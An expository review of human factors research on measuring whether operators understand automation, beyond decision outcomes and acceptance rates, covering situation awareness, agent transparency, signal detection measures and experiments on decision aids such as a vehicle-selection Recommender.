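# Measuring an operator's understanding of automation separately from correct outcomes

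## The question and the three things a study can measure

Human factors researchers study how people work with machines. Much of their work concerns automation, which is technology that does a task a person used to do or advises the person who still does it. Most automated systems have an operator, a person who approves the system's suggestions, watches the screens or takes over when the machine gets something wrong. Researchers usually test the operator and the automation together, as a team. They can measure whether the team's decisions were right, how often the operator followed the automation, and whether the operator understood what the automation was doing and why. Measuring understanding takes extra work, and many researchers leave it out.

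A series of experiments at the University of Western Australia uses a task that makes a good example. In one version, from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), a student plays an operator who must send one of two uninhabited vehicles to search an area on a map. Each vehicle has a score for travel time, for fuel and for how easily an outsider could discover it. These scores have different weights in the mission, perhaps 80, 10 and 10 percent, and conditions such as rain along a vehicle's route raise or lower them. A program called the Recommender uses the same figures to recommend one vehicle as Plan A. The operator has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose the other vehicle, Plan B. On a quarter of the missions, the Recommender leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect, and Plan B is the right answer.

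The Recommender is a decision aid: automation that recommends an action which the operator may accept or reject.

### Outcomes, acceptance and understanding

An outcome measure scores the team's final decision or action. In the vehicle task, the outcome measures are the share of missions on which the operator sent the right vehicle and the time each decision took.

The acceptance rate is the share of all recommendations that the operator follows. It can differ widely between people with the same outcome score. If the Recommender is right on 75 of 100 missions, an operator who always clicks Plan A gets 75 missions right, with an acceptance rate of 100 percent. Another operator who accepts 60 of the 75 correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones also gets 75 right, but with an acceptance rate of 70 percent. Researchers therefore often split acceptance into two measures. The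 hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts (80 percent for the second operator), and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects (60 percent). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies of human-AI decision-making, lists similar measures: accuracy, the fraction of decisions that agree with the AI, the fraction in which people switch to its answer, and rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

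All of these numbers come from the same clicks. When there are two options and a known right answer, the hit rate, the correct rejection rate and the aid's reliability together determine the outcome score.

Clicks are less direct evidence of understanding. Suppose the Recommender did not account for rain on the route of Plan A, and the operator chose Plan B. She may have noticed the omission, ignored the Recommender and done the calculations herself, or felt that the Recommender was about due for a mistake. The record is the same in each case. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter has to use a probe, which is a question with a checkable answer, such as which condition the Recommender left out or which vehicle it would have recommended if the rain had been on the other route.

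Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, came close to this with the same vehicle task. After choosing a vehicle, participants who had seen the system's calculations had three seconds to mark them "Accurate" or "Inaccurate". On some missions the system made an error too small to change its recommendation, so the right response was to accept the advice and then press "Inaccurate". The experimenters gave no recommendation on half of the missions. When they gave one, correct vehicle choices rose from 85 to 89 percent, while correct judgements of the calculations fell very slightly, from 94 to 93 percent. The judgement was a second score that did not simply follow the first. It covers only part of understanding, because a person can tell that a figure is wrong without grasping how the system arrived at it.

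The question is whether a test of operators' understanding is worth adding when we already know how their decisions turned out and how often they accepted the automation's advice. It matters to researchers comparing two displays, testers who have to approve a system, and organisations that run one and want to know whether their operators would catch its errors. Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a measure improves a prediction beyond the measures already in use.

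This is a narrower question than whether operators need to understand their automation. Even if that understanding is essential, a separate test could be redundant because all the effects of understanding might already show in operators' decisions. Operators could also do well on the test missions for reasons that would not help them on the next one. A probe of their understanding would then show a problem that the outcome score missed.

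### Transparency

In most of the relevant experiments, researchers tried to improve understanding by changing how much information the automation displayed about itself. In the low-transparency version of the vehicle task, a table shows how the Recommender weighted the three scores. The high-transparency version also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, and bar charts of how it arrived at the figures, with a symbol above the bar for each condition it considered. If the Recommender overlooked the rain, the chart has no rain symbol, and an operator can see the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

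Transparency in this sense is display or instruction that shows what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call this "seeing-into". They distinguish it from "seeing-through", where the user hardly notices the system, as when a remotely operated robot has so little delay that its operator feels present at the other end. Many designers use the three-level Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. The first level covers the automation's goals, status and proposed action, the second its reasoning, and the third its predictions and their uncertainty. A recent paper on fighter aviation, *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy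 teaming in future fighter aviation*, warns, however, that indiscriminate disclosure can add to the pilot's workload.

Some definitions of transparency describe the display, and others describe what the operator understands. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for the Australian defence department's research arm, defined transparency as the operator's awareness of what an autonomous system does and intends. The US National Academies defined it as providing "a real-time understanding of the actions of the AI system". On definitions like these, an experimenter who adds bar charts to a screen would still have to test what the operator understood to show that the system is transparent. On the display definition, the bar charts are enough, and whether they produced any understanding is a separate question. The display definition is safer for discussing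 measurement because it does not assume that the display produces understanding.

### What the operator is there to do

How easily an experimenter can score outcomes depends on the operator's job, and van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the experiments in their review by role. They searched three databases for peer-reviewed experiments, published from 2000 to the start of 2021, that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical work. Each experiment had to measure at least one of operator performance, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, the operator's grasp of what is going on and what comes next). The search returned 1,714 records, and they read 59 papers in full and kept 17.

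In six of the 17 studies, the operator responded to proposals, as in the vehicle task. In one, participants acted as air traffic controllers and accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart. In another, airline pilots checked an automated planner's choice of alternative landing sites. In tasks like these, the experimenter can usually decide beforehand which answer is right, and every proposal yields a score.

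In five experiments, the operator supervised automation that acted by itself, stepping in when needed. In the simplest, participants put a small robot back on its track whenever it strayed. In the most complex, one of the experiments in Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, licensed nuclear operators supervised automation that carried out plant procedures itself. Studies of this role can measure outcomes, such as how fast the operator responds to an upset or whether the start-up sequence finishes, but these depend partly on the automation. When nothing goes wrong, attentive and inattentive operators have much the same outcomes.

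In the remaining six experiments, participants only watched a self-driving vehicle or an automated wingman and could not change what it did. In one experiment that Bhaskara describes, by Selkowitz and colleagues, they followed a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Whenever the simulation paused, they answered questions about the robot's status, its reasoning and what would result from its actions. They also had to spot targets in the surroundings, which provided a performance score, but for a different task from monitoring the robot. Only one of the six experiments combined measures of situation awareness, workload and performance, and the other five recorded no operator performance. The reviewers found this understandable, since the participants had nothing to do.

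Newer work still has this gap. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated autonomous car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in on each. Participants followed the scene on screens, through a vibrating vest, or with both, then reported aloud how many hazards there had been, where, and in what order. These reports could have been checked for accuracy, but Wang and colleagues chose to analyse participants' own ratings of their awareness and workload instead, so their finding that the vest improved awareness describes how aware people felt.

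Scoring is easiest when the automation makes proposals. However, Tatasciore and colleagues caution that experts outside the laboratory tend to supervise automation and intervene if they must, or to monitor it, rather than answer isolated pieces of advice.

### A divided practice

Nine of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review measured situation awareness, but not all of them tested understanding. Their instruments ranged from questions with checkable answers to operators' ratings of their own awareness and of their confidence in it. In 2017, Bhaskara found five studies of transparency, of which only the one by Selkowitz and colleagues had measured situation awareness.

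Bhaskara thought this a weakness because of the theory behind the experiments. According to that theory, transparency gives the operator an accurate mental model, that is, lasting beliefs about how the system works and when it fails. The mental model then leads to well-placed trust, and so to better awareness and decisions. Studies that change the display and score only decisions don't test the steps in between. Bhaskara therefore asked future researchers to measure situation awareness and the accuracy of mental models directly.

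In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 ship's navigators on information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. They measured awareness, workload and task performance. *FleetScape* (2026) studied pilots supervising fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. It combined questions asked while the simulation was frozen with the pilots' own ratings and a count of the inspection work each drone completed.

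Other studies have left out situation awareness. In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found that higher transparency brought more accurate use of the advice, faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust, but made no difference to how often people rejected wrong advice. They took this as strong support for transparency as a design principle, and noted that they had not measured situation awareness. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), which pooled measures from six experiments on the vehicle task, does not include it either. Leaving it out is defensible if a designer wants transparency to improve decisions, since the studies scored that directly.

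In the 2022 review, only one of the six experiments in which operators answered proposals measured situation awareness, compared with eight of the 11 on supervising and monitoring. Researchers seem to measure awareness mostly when there are no correct answers to score operators against. That is sensible within each experiment, but finding out whether one kind of measure adds to the other requires experiments that use both. Only five of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, workload and performance together.

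## What it means to understand automation

People use "understanding" to mean several different things. In the vehicle task, an operator may know the state of the world, such as that it is raining on Plan A's route. She may know what the automation is doing now, which is recommending the first vehicle and giving travel time 80 percent of the weight. She may know why it recommends that vehicle: the vehicle has the best travel time in the Recommender's figures, which leave out the rain. She may know when the Recommender tends to fail, perhaps on missions with several conditions to consider. Or she may only feel that she understands the automation.

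An operator can have some of this knowledge without the rest. After an hour with the Recommender, she may know that it often misses rain but not notice that it has done so this time. Someone new to the task may spot the missing rain symbol at once without knowing whether such errors are common. Operators can also feel that they understand the automation whether or not they have any of this knowledge. When they rate their own awareness after a task, as in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they report that feeling, which may not match what they know.

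### Situation awareness

Researchers who test what operators know usually start from situation awareness (SA), which the human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined in 1988. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a committee's review of research for the US military, uses her definition, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, level 2 is "the comprehension of their meaning", and level 3 is "the projection of their status in the near future". In an example from Endsley's work, given by Bhaskara, a military pilot sees three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place (level 1), infers their objectives (level 2), and judges how likely they are to attack (level 3).

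The elements can include the automation itself. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, a 1990 paper, used "situational awareness" for a crew's "moment by moment ability to monitor and understand" the aircraft, its systems and its surroundings. The National Academies committee wanted research on people's awareness of an AI system to consider the system's status, goals and assignments, the validity of its data, its confidence and its projected actions.

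Endsley's levels describe the depth of an operator's awareness, but not its subject. A pilot may be able to predict the weather for the next half hour (level 3) but know nothing about the autopilot except that it is on (level 1). A reader who sees a high score for level 2 SA still has to find out whether the questions concerned the weather or the autopilot.

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) used "situation awareness" only for a state of knowledge and called the processes that produce it "situation assessment". Limits on attention and working memory restrict how much situation awareness an operator can have at any moment.

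### Mental models

A mental model lasts longer than situation awareness, which changes from moment to moment. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) write in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* that mental models help people describe and predict the world. In the vehicle task, the belief that the Recommender sometimes leaves out rain is part of a mental model. Knowing that it left out rain on this mission is situation awareness, which stops being useful once the next mission begins.

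In Endsley's theory, mental models help people cope with the limits of attention and working memory. An operator who expects the Recommender to miss rain can look for the rain symbol first instead of having to check every figure in 25 seconds.

Whether an operator can learn a fact about automation once or must keep track of it depends on how fast it changes. If an autopilot always controls altitude and the pilot always steers, the pilot can learn this once. If they pass tasks back and forth during the flight, she has to keep track of who is doing what. The National Academies committee expected this to become more common as people and AI systems share tasks more flexibly. *Situation Awareness* (Wickens, 2015), an article that strongly endorses the concept, makes a related distinction between long-term and working memory and connects it with how quickly the information changes.

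Some mental models also let an operator predict more than others. Bhaskara describes an example by Lyons, who proposed a different model of transparency in 2013. A robot combines satellite images with ground sensor readings to find places where there may be an emergency. An operator who knows this can expect trouble if someone has tampered with the sensors, even if that has never happened before. An operator who knows only that the robot has been right nine times out of ten can estimate how often it will fail, but can't recognise when it is likely to.

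### The agent transparency model

Chen and colleagues built their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model on Endsley's theory, and it also has three levels. However, their levels classify the information an interface gives the operator about the automation (the "agent"): its status and plans (level 1), its reasoning (level 2) and its predictions (level 3).

Displays described in Bhaskara's review illustrate the difference. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy with help from a route-planning agent. The simplest message, "Change to convoy path recommended", gave only level 1 information. A fuller version added level 2 information by giving a reason, which was dense fog in the area. The squad robot's display in Selkowitz and colleagues' experiment also had level 3 information. One, two or three red blocks showed whether the robot predicted low, moderate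 or severe resource use. A half-transparent block meant the higher figure was possible but not certain.

Endsley's levels build on each other, since a pilot can't interpret aircraft that she hasn't noticed. Chen and colleagues did not think theirs had to. An operator in a hurry may be able to decide well if she knows what the agent proposes and what it expects to happen, even if she doesn't know its reasoning. Level 3 information also doesn't guarantee level 3 awareness. An operator may see three red blocks that represent a prediction but forget what they stand for. She has perceived the prediction without comprehending it, which is level 1 awareness of level 3 information.

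The part of the model about knowing when the automation fails comes from Lee and See's work on trust. They held that trust depends on the automation's purpose, process (how it works) and performance. Chen and colleagues illustrated performance with an uninhabited vehicle that is unreliable in a certain terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser. An operator who learns this should trust the vehicle less in that terrain. Chen and colleagues stressed that they did not expect trust always to rise with transparency, so higher trust is not in itself a sign of better understanding.

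### Three hard cases

The first case is an operator who can recite the manual but is still surprised when the automation changes mode. A mode is a setting that determines how a system behaves. A ship's autopilot may hold a compass heading in one mode and follow a planned track in another. Such surprises are common enough that SA Technologies, Endsley's company, put typical reactions on a slide in 2000: "What is it doing now?", "Why is it doing that?" and "Well I've never seen that before!" The company blamed complex systems, displays that don't make mode changes stand out, and too little training in modes that rarely occur.

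This operator may have a good mental model but poor situation awareness, as Endsley defines them. She knows what both modes do, but she may have missed the change, or seen the new label on the screen and failed to connect it with the page she had learned. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's taxonomy of errors, which separates these possibilities. Level 1 errors include failing to monitor information and failing to notice it because it is hard to detect. Lacking a mental model or using the wrong one is a level 2 or 3 error.

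The manual may also have been incomplete. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, recall that nobody had told pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX about the software that forced the plane's nose down in two fatal accidents.

A written exam on the manual would not reveal any of these problems. During the task, a tester could ask the operator which mode the autopilot is in, to see whether she noticed the change. If she did, the tester could ask what the autopilot will do next, to see whether she knows what the change means. The right remedy depends on her answers. A more noticeable mode display would help an operator who missed the change, but not one whose manual never mentioned the mode.

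The second case is an operator who rejects bad advice because of a rule she has memorised. Suppose a convoy operator works with an agent whose cameras can't see obstacles in fog. Her instructor has told her never to accept a new route in fog, so when the agent recommends one, she correctly rejects it. She knows something about when the agent fails, but not why. She would pass a test that asked whether to accept the route but fail one that asked what was wrong with it.

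As long as the rule fits the situation, it makes little difference that she doesn't know the reason for it. It matters when the convoy meets smoke, which blinds the cameras just as fog does but isn't covered by the rule. It would also matter if engineers fitted a sensor that works in fog, because she would then reject good routes. Hollnagel and Dekker cite evidence that breaking rules can be safer than following them in unusual situations, which the people who wrote the rules may not have imagined. An operator who knows the reason for a rule is more likely to recognise when to break it.

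But a tester could find this out without questioning the operator, by running a few tests with smoke and seeing that she accepts bad routes. Test outcomes can replace a question about reasons if the tester thinks of the right conditions to include. The question is more useful when the tester can't list those conditions or can't stage them.

In the third case, what a crew knows is spread over several people and their displays. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a study by Cook and Woods of operating theatres where anaesthetic teams monitored patients on heart-lung bypass. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the pressure sensors, labelled each channel, set the sensors to zero and arranged the channels on the screen. The staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up again every time. During the operation, an anaesthetist can read a blood pressure from the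 screen without knowing which sensor is plugged in where.

Salmon, Stanton and other supporters of distributed situation awareness treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people, tools and displays, so they think it is a mistake to look for understanding in any one person's head. Endsley rejected this view in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015). She argued that objects are not aware of anything, and that information the decision maker has not noticed is not situation awareness. Her critics replied that she had misunderstood them. They said they wanted to study how people and their tools work together to use information, and had not meant that it is enough for the information to exist somewhere in the system.

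Endsley's account allows for a division of labour. She defined team SA as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their responsibilities require. The anaesthetist therefore doesn't need to know about the plugs, but must notice a falling blood pressure even if a technician already has. Shared SA concerns only what two members both need to know, and they may need to draw different conclusions from it. In the National Academies' example, an air operations officer has to know how the weather will affect flights, and an army officer how it will affect troops and supply vehicles.

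On Endsley's view, the tester questions each team member about what their job requires them to know, whereas on the distributed view, the tester follows the information and checks whether it reaches the right person in time. Questioning individuals tests an operator's understanding more directly, but the tester may attribute an error to the wrong person. If a technician has swapped two labels, the anaesthetist will give the wrong answer about a pressure even though she read it correctly.

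### The dispute over situation awareness

Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a scientific concept. Sarter and Woods, who study how pilots work with cockpit automation, wrote in 1995 that it is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". If so, saying that a pilot lost situation awareness does not explain anything. It would be more informative to say that she was looking at another display or had forgotten an instruction.

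In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized their field for relying on folk models. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of operators to stop checking automation that usually works. A folk model, in their sense, replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. It also can't be proved wrong, and people soon apply it to situations it was never meant for. They proposed that researchers focus less on uncertain mental states and more on how people perform, which is an argument against testing operators' understanding.

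A related objection is that explaining failures by a loss of situation awareness is circular. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, thought the concept useful for describing something worth studying, but warned against treating it as a cause. Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, illustrated the circle with a short dialogue in which an operator's complacency explains her loss of situation awareness, but that loss is the only evidence that she was complacent. He added that after an accident anyone can find something the operator didn't know, so calling this a loss of situation awareness only means that we now know more than she did. The phrase can also do harm, because prosecutors have used it as evidence of negligence.

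Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the 2004 paper in 2008 by pointing to a large body of experiments that had measured situation awareness, mental workload and trust through behaviour, physiology and people's own ratings. They also argued that situation awareness is distinct from performance because an operator's beliefs can be checked against the true state of the world, so the concept can be proved wrong. Endsley replied in 2015 that her critics had misunderstood her model. Her distinction between a state of knowledge and the processes behind it already answers part of Sarter and Woods's objection. For example, attention and memory produce a pilot's knowledge that the autopilot is in heading mode, but they are distinct from that knowledge.

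These replies work well for experiments. Suppose a researcher pauses a flight simulation, asks the pilot which mode the autopilot is in, and then records whether the pilot makes an error five minutes later. The researcher scores the answer before any error happens, so the score can't depend on the error, and the explanation is no longer circular. If pilots who answered correctly made as many errors as the rest, that would count against the theory.

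The replies to Dekker's objection are much weaker for accident investigations, where nobody questioned the pilot beforehand and the investigator infers what she knew from her actions and the flight records. The objection still applies whenever the accident itself is the only evidence that she lost situation awareness.

The argument continues. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, wrote that Parasuraman and colleagues had "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique, and cited evidence that measures of situation awareness predict performance. de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, agreed that they do but did not think this was enough to make the concept valid. In their view, nearly all self-ratings correlate somewhat with performance, whatever they are supposed to measure. Researchers would still have to show that low situation awareness differs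 from being distracted, forgetful or convinced that one could have done better. One way is to measure each of these by several methods and check that two measures of situation awareness agree more closely with each other than either does with a measure of distraction.

This last objection is strong against self-ratings and against any single score for "situation awareness", but weaker against specific questions. Whether the pilot knew that the autopilot was in heading mode is a matter of fact, even if situation awareness is only a label. Specific questions also provide the measurable parts that Dekker and Hollnagel found missing. A researcher who adds up twenty such answers and calls the total situation awareness is making a larger claim, and has to show that the answers belong in one score.

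### Naming what a test is about

A researcher who wants to test understanding therefore has to decide which kind to test, because each requires a different question, and often a different moment to ask it. The vehicle task could have questions like these:

| What the test is about | Example of a question | When to ask it |
|---|---|---|
| The state of the world | Is it raining on the route of Plan A? | During the mission |
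| What the automation is doing now | Which score has the Recommender weighted most heavily? | During the mission |
| Why it recommends this vehicle | Which vehicle would it have recommended if fuel had counted for 80 percent? | Straight after the decision |
| When it tends to fail | Which of these ten new missions is it most likely to get wrong? | After the session |
| The feeling of understanding | How well do you understand the Recommender, from 1 to 7? | At any time, for comparison with the other answers |

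The question about why is the hardest to design. When the Recommender works properly, it gives the right answer, so an operator who ignores it and does her own calculations can predict its recommendation without knowing anything about it. To find out whether she understands the Recommender, the researcher has to use missions on which it has made a mistake. Suppose it has left out the rain, and a change in the weights would lead it to recommend a vehicle other than the best one. Only an operator who knows how it reaches its recommendations, including the mistake, will predict that choice.

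## What outcomes and acceptance rates show

Even without asking any of these questions, a researcher knows what the operator chose on every mission. Each choice falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the Recommender was right and whether the operator followed it.

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Hit | Disuse |
| Advice is wrong | Misuse | Correct rejection |

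With only two vehicles to choose from, the operator sends the right one whenever she makes a hit or a correct rejection. Let r be the share of recommendations that are right, H the hit rate and CR the correct rejection rate. Then:

outcome score = r × H + (1 − r) × CR

acceptance rate = r × H + (1 − r) × (1 − CR)

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well an operator is doing. Suppose the Recommender is right 75 percent of the time, and one operator accepts 75 percent of its recommendations at random. She accepts 75 percent of the right recommendations (her hit rate) and rejects 25 percent of the wrong ones (her correct rejection rate), so she sends the right vehicle on 62.5 percent of missions. If she accepted every recommendation, she would send the right vehicle on 75 percent. Another operator accepts 91 percent of the right recommendations and rejects 73 percent of the wrong ones.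 He also accepts 75 percent overall, but he sends the right vehicle on 86.5 percent of missions.

The acceptance rate is much more useful alongside the outcome score. If the researcher knows r, she can solve the two equations for H and CR. For example, CR = ½ [1 + (outcome score − acceptance rate) / (1 − r)]. For the second operator this is ½ (1 + 0.115 / 0.25), or 73 percent. If a study of a two-option task reports reliability, outcomes and acceptance, readers can therefore calculate all four groups in the table.

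### Sensitivity and bias

An operator who becomes more willing to accept recommendations in general will accept more right ones (hits) and reject fewer wrong ones (correct rejections), though she is no better at telling them apart. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate willingness from skill. It assumes that each recommendation gives the operator some impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but a wrong one sometimes looks better than a right one. The operator accepts a recommendation whenever her impression of it is above a certain threshold.

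Two numbers describe her behaviour. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression of right advice and that of wrong advice. Response bias, written c, is how far her threshold lies from the midpoint between the two averages. Researchers calculate them from the hit rate and the correct rejection rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(1 − CR)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(1 − CR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong advice both follow normal curves with the same spread.

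For the operator who accepts at random, H and 1 − CR are both .75. Her d′ is 0, which means she can't tell right advice from wrong, and her c is −0.67. For the other operator, z(.91) is 1.34 and z(.27) is −0.61, so his d′ is 1.95 and his c is about −0.36. Both values of c are negative, so both operators lean towards accepting.

Leaning toward acceptance is reasonable when an aid is right three times out of four. With a d′ of 1.95, an operator gets the most missions right when c equals ln[(1 − r) / r] / d′, or about −0.56, so the second operator is slightly too reluctant to accept. This barely lowers his score, since the best he could do is 86.9 percent. The calculation assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If following wrong advice could lose a vehicle and rejecting right advice only wasted some fuel, he should accept advice less readily. To call an operator over-reliant, a researcher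 has to know how reliable the aid is and how much harm each kind of error does.

### What transparency changed in the vehicle task

The second operator's rates are averages from real students. In their 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues trained 131 undergraduates on the vehicle task, including 20 practice missions without the Recommender. Each student then completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency display, and half the students used the high-transparency display first. The Recommender was right on 75 missions in each set of 100, and after every mission the students learned whether it had been right and whether they had. About half the students also saw how confident the Recommender was in its advice. The results below are from the 64 who did not.

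| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .85 | .91 |
| Correct rejection rate | .72 | .73 |
| Mean d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Mean c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Mean time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

By the formula above, the students' outcome score rose from about 82 percent to 86.5 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from accepting correct advice more often. In a block of 100 missions, the higher hit rate adds four or five correct choices, and the higher correct rejection rate adds a quarter of one.

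The mean d′ of 2.18 is higher than the 1.95 that the formula gives for a hit rate of .91 and a correct rejection rate of .73, because Tatasciore and colleagues calculated d′ for each student and then averaged. Averaging the rates first gives a different result because z climbs steeply near 0 and 100 percent. For example, two students with hit rates of 99 and 83 percent average 91 percent, and z(.91) is 1.34, but the average of z(.99) and z(.83) is 1.64. A perfect score would make z infinite, so the experimenters treated a student who accepted all 75 correct recommendations as having accepted 74.5. Comparing d′ across studies requires knowing which method each one used.

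The rise in d′ shows that the students were better at telling right advice from wrong when they had more information, and the change in c shows that they were also more inclined to accept advice. The first change raised the rate of correct rejections and the second lowered it, so the rate hardly moved. With a d′ of 1.95 and their earlier bias of −0.23, the students would have rejected about 77 percent of the wrong recommendations instead of 73 percent. Their outcome score would have been almost the same, at about 86 percent, because they would also have rejected a few more of the right ones.

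The students' understanding is harder to judge. Some may have compared the Recommender's work with the map and accepted the advice because they found no mistake. Others may have used the bar charts to avoid doing much of the arithmetic themselves, which requires no idea of how the Recommender tends to fail. The charts may also have made the advice more convincing. That can't have been their only effect, because the students didn't also accept more wrong advice, but it could have been one of several.

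The correct rejections are just as ambiguous, because the students could have made most of them by working out the answer themselves. During practice, they chose the right vehicle on 84 percent of missions without advice.

Bias can change without sensitivity, as it did among the students who saw the Recommender's confidence. Advice labeled "highly confident" had a 90 percent chance of being right, and advice labeled "somewhat confident" had a 60 percent chance. When the Recommender was highly confident, students accepted more of the right advice (91 percent, against 87 when it was somewhat confident) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64 percent against 74). Their c moved from −0.23 to −0.53, while d′ stayed about the same. This was a reasonable response to what they had learned about the labels. Knowledge of when the automation fails can therefore appear as a change in bias, which a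 researcher would miss by looking only at d′ within each level of confidence.

A score can include a test of understanding. In an earlier experiment with 193 participants, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) counted a hit only if the participant accepted correct advice and also judged correctly whether the Recommender's information was accurate. This makes a hit better evidence that the participant understood what she was doing. But a low hit rate could then mean either that people rejected good advice or that they accepted it and misjudged the information. To find out whether the judgement provides information beyond the choice, researchers need to score the two separately, as the same group did in 2025.

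### Accepting more of everything

An overall outcome score can stay the same while people's behaviour changes a good deal. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which people used an AI's advice to classify the sentiment of texts and to answer multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test. Participants who also saw explanations of the advice did better than those who didn't when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. These effects largely cancelled out, so the explanations brought no significant improvement overall, but they seem to have made people more willing to accept whatever the AI recommended.

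If an aid is right more often than it is wrong, making people more willing to accept its advice will raise the outcome score. This may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a 2026 experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another, but their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

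Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found something similar with students who steered a simulated ship away from collisions. A decision aid called Caskade recommended which way to turn. In the first of two experiments, with 72 students, 28 of Caskade's 32 recommended turns were correct. Students followed its correct advice 72 percent of the time and its wrong advice 68 percent of the time. These averages give a d′ of only about 0.1, which means the students could hardly tell good advice from bad. Still, those who followed Caskade more often tended to have higher scores (the correlation was .62), as one would expect when the aid is usually correct.

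In the second experiment, with 56 students, Caskade made more errors, and the students were somewhat better at spotting them. They followed 75 percent of its correct advice and 57 percent of its wrong advice. Half of them saw a figure for Caskade's confidence next to each recommendation, but this made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice or how safely they steered.

Pharmer and colleagues also asked the students how much they trusted Caskade. Trust and acceptance correlated at .45 in the first experiment, and at .59 and .67 in the two groups of the second. Squared, these correlations mean that trust accounted for 20 to 45 percent of the variation in acceptance. A study of AI advice, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports a correlation of .425 between how much people said they relied on the system and how often they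 agreed with it. Researchers who want to know whether people follow advice should therefore count how often they do, rather than ask about trust.

### Comparing the first answer with the final one

In the vehicle task, the operator sees the Recommender's advice from the start, so the experimenter doesn't know what she would have chosen without it. If she was going to choose Plan A anyway, her acceptance isn't evidence that she relied on the Recommender.

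Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, dealt with this by having people answer twice, once before seeing the advice and once after. They then looked only at cases where the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. This gives two measures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
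- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

In one experiment, 200 people recruited online had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw which words had influenced the verdict and by how much. RAIR was 29.6 percent without these explanations and 38.9 percent with them. RSR was 71.9 percent without them and 69.5 percent with them, a difference that was not significant.

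Recording people's first answers revealed a difference between the two groups that their final answers alone would not have shown. The groups' final accuracy, 53.9 and 56.3 percent, did not differ significantly. But compared with their accuracy on their own, people without explanations lost 1.6 points and people with explanations gained 2.5 points, a significant difference.

Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the explanations had not simply made people follow the AI more, because RSR did not fall significantly. But judging by their test statistics, RSR could have fallen by up to about ten points, which is as large as the rise in RAIR, so the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The AI was 86 percent accurate in general, but the experimenters selected the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. This gave them plenty of errors to study, but it means the accuracy figures don't show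 how well people would do with the same AI in ordinary use.

Other explanations have had a clearer downside. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, meaning they more often switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong. They also had a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation, meaning they more often gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

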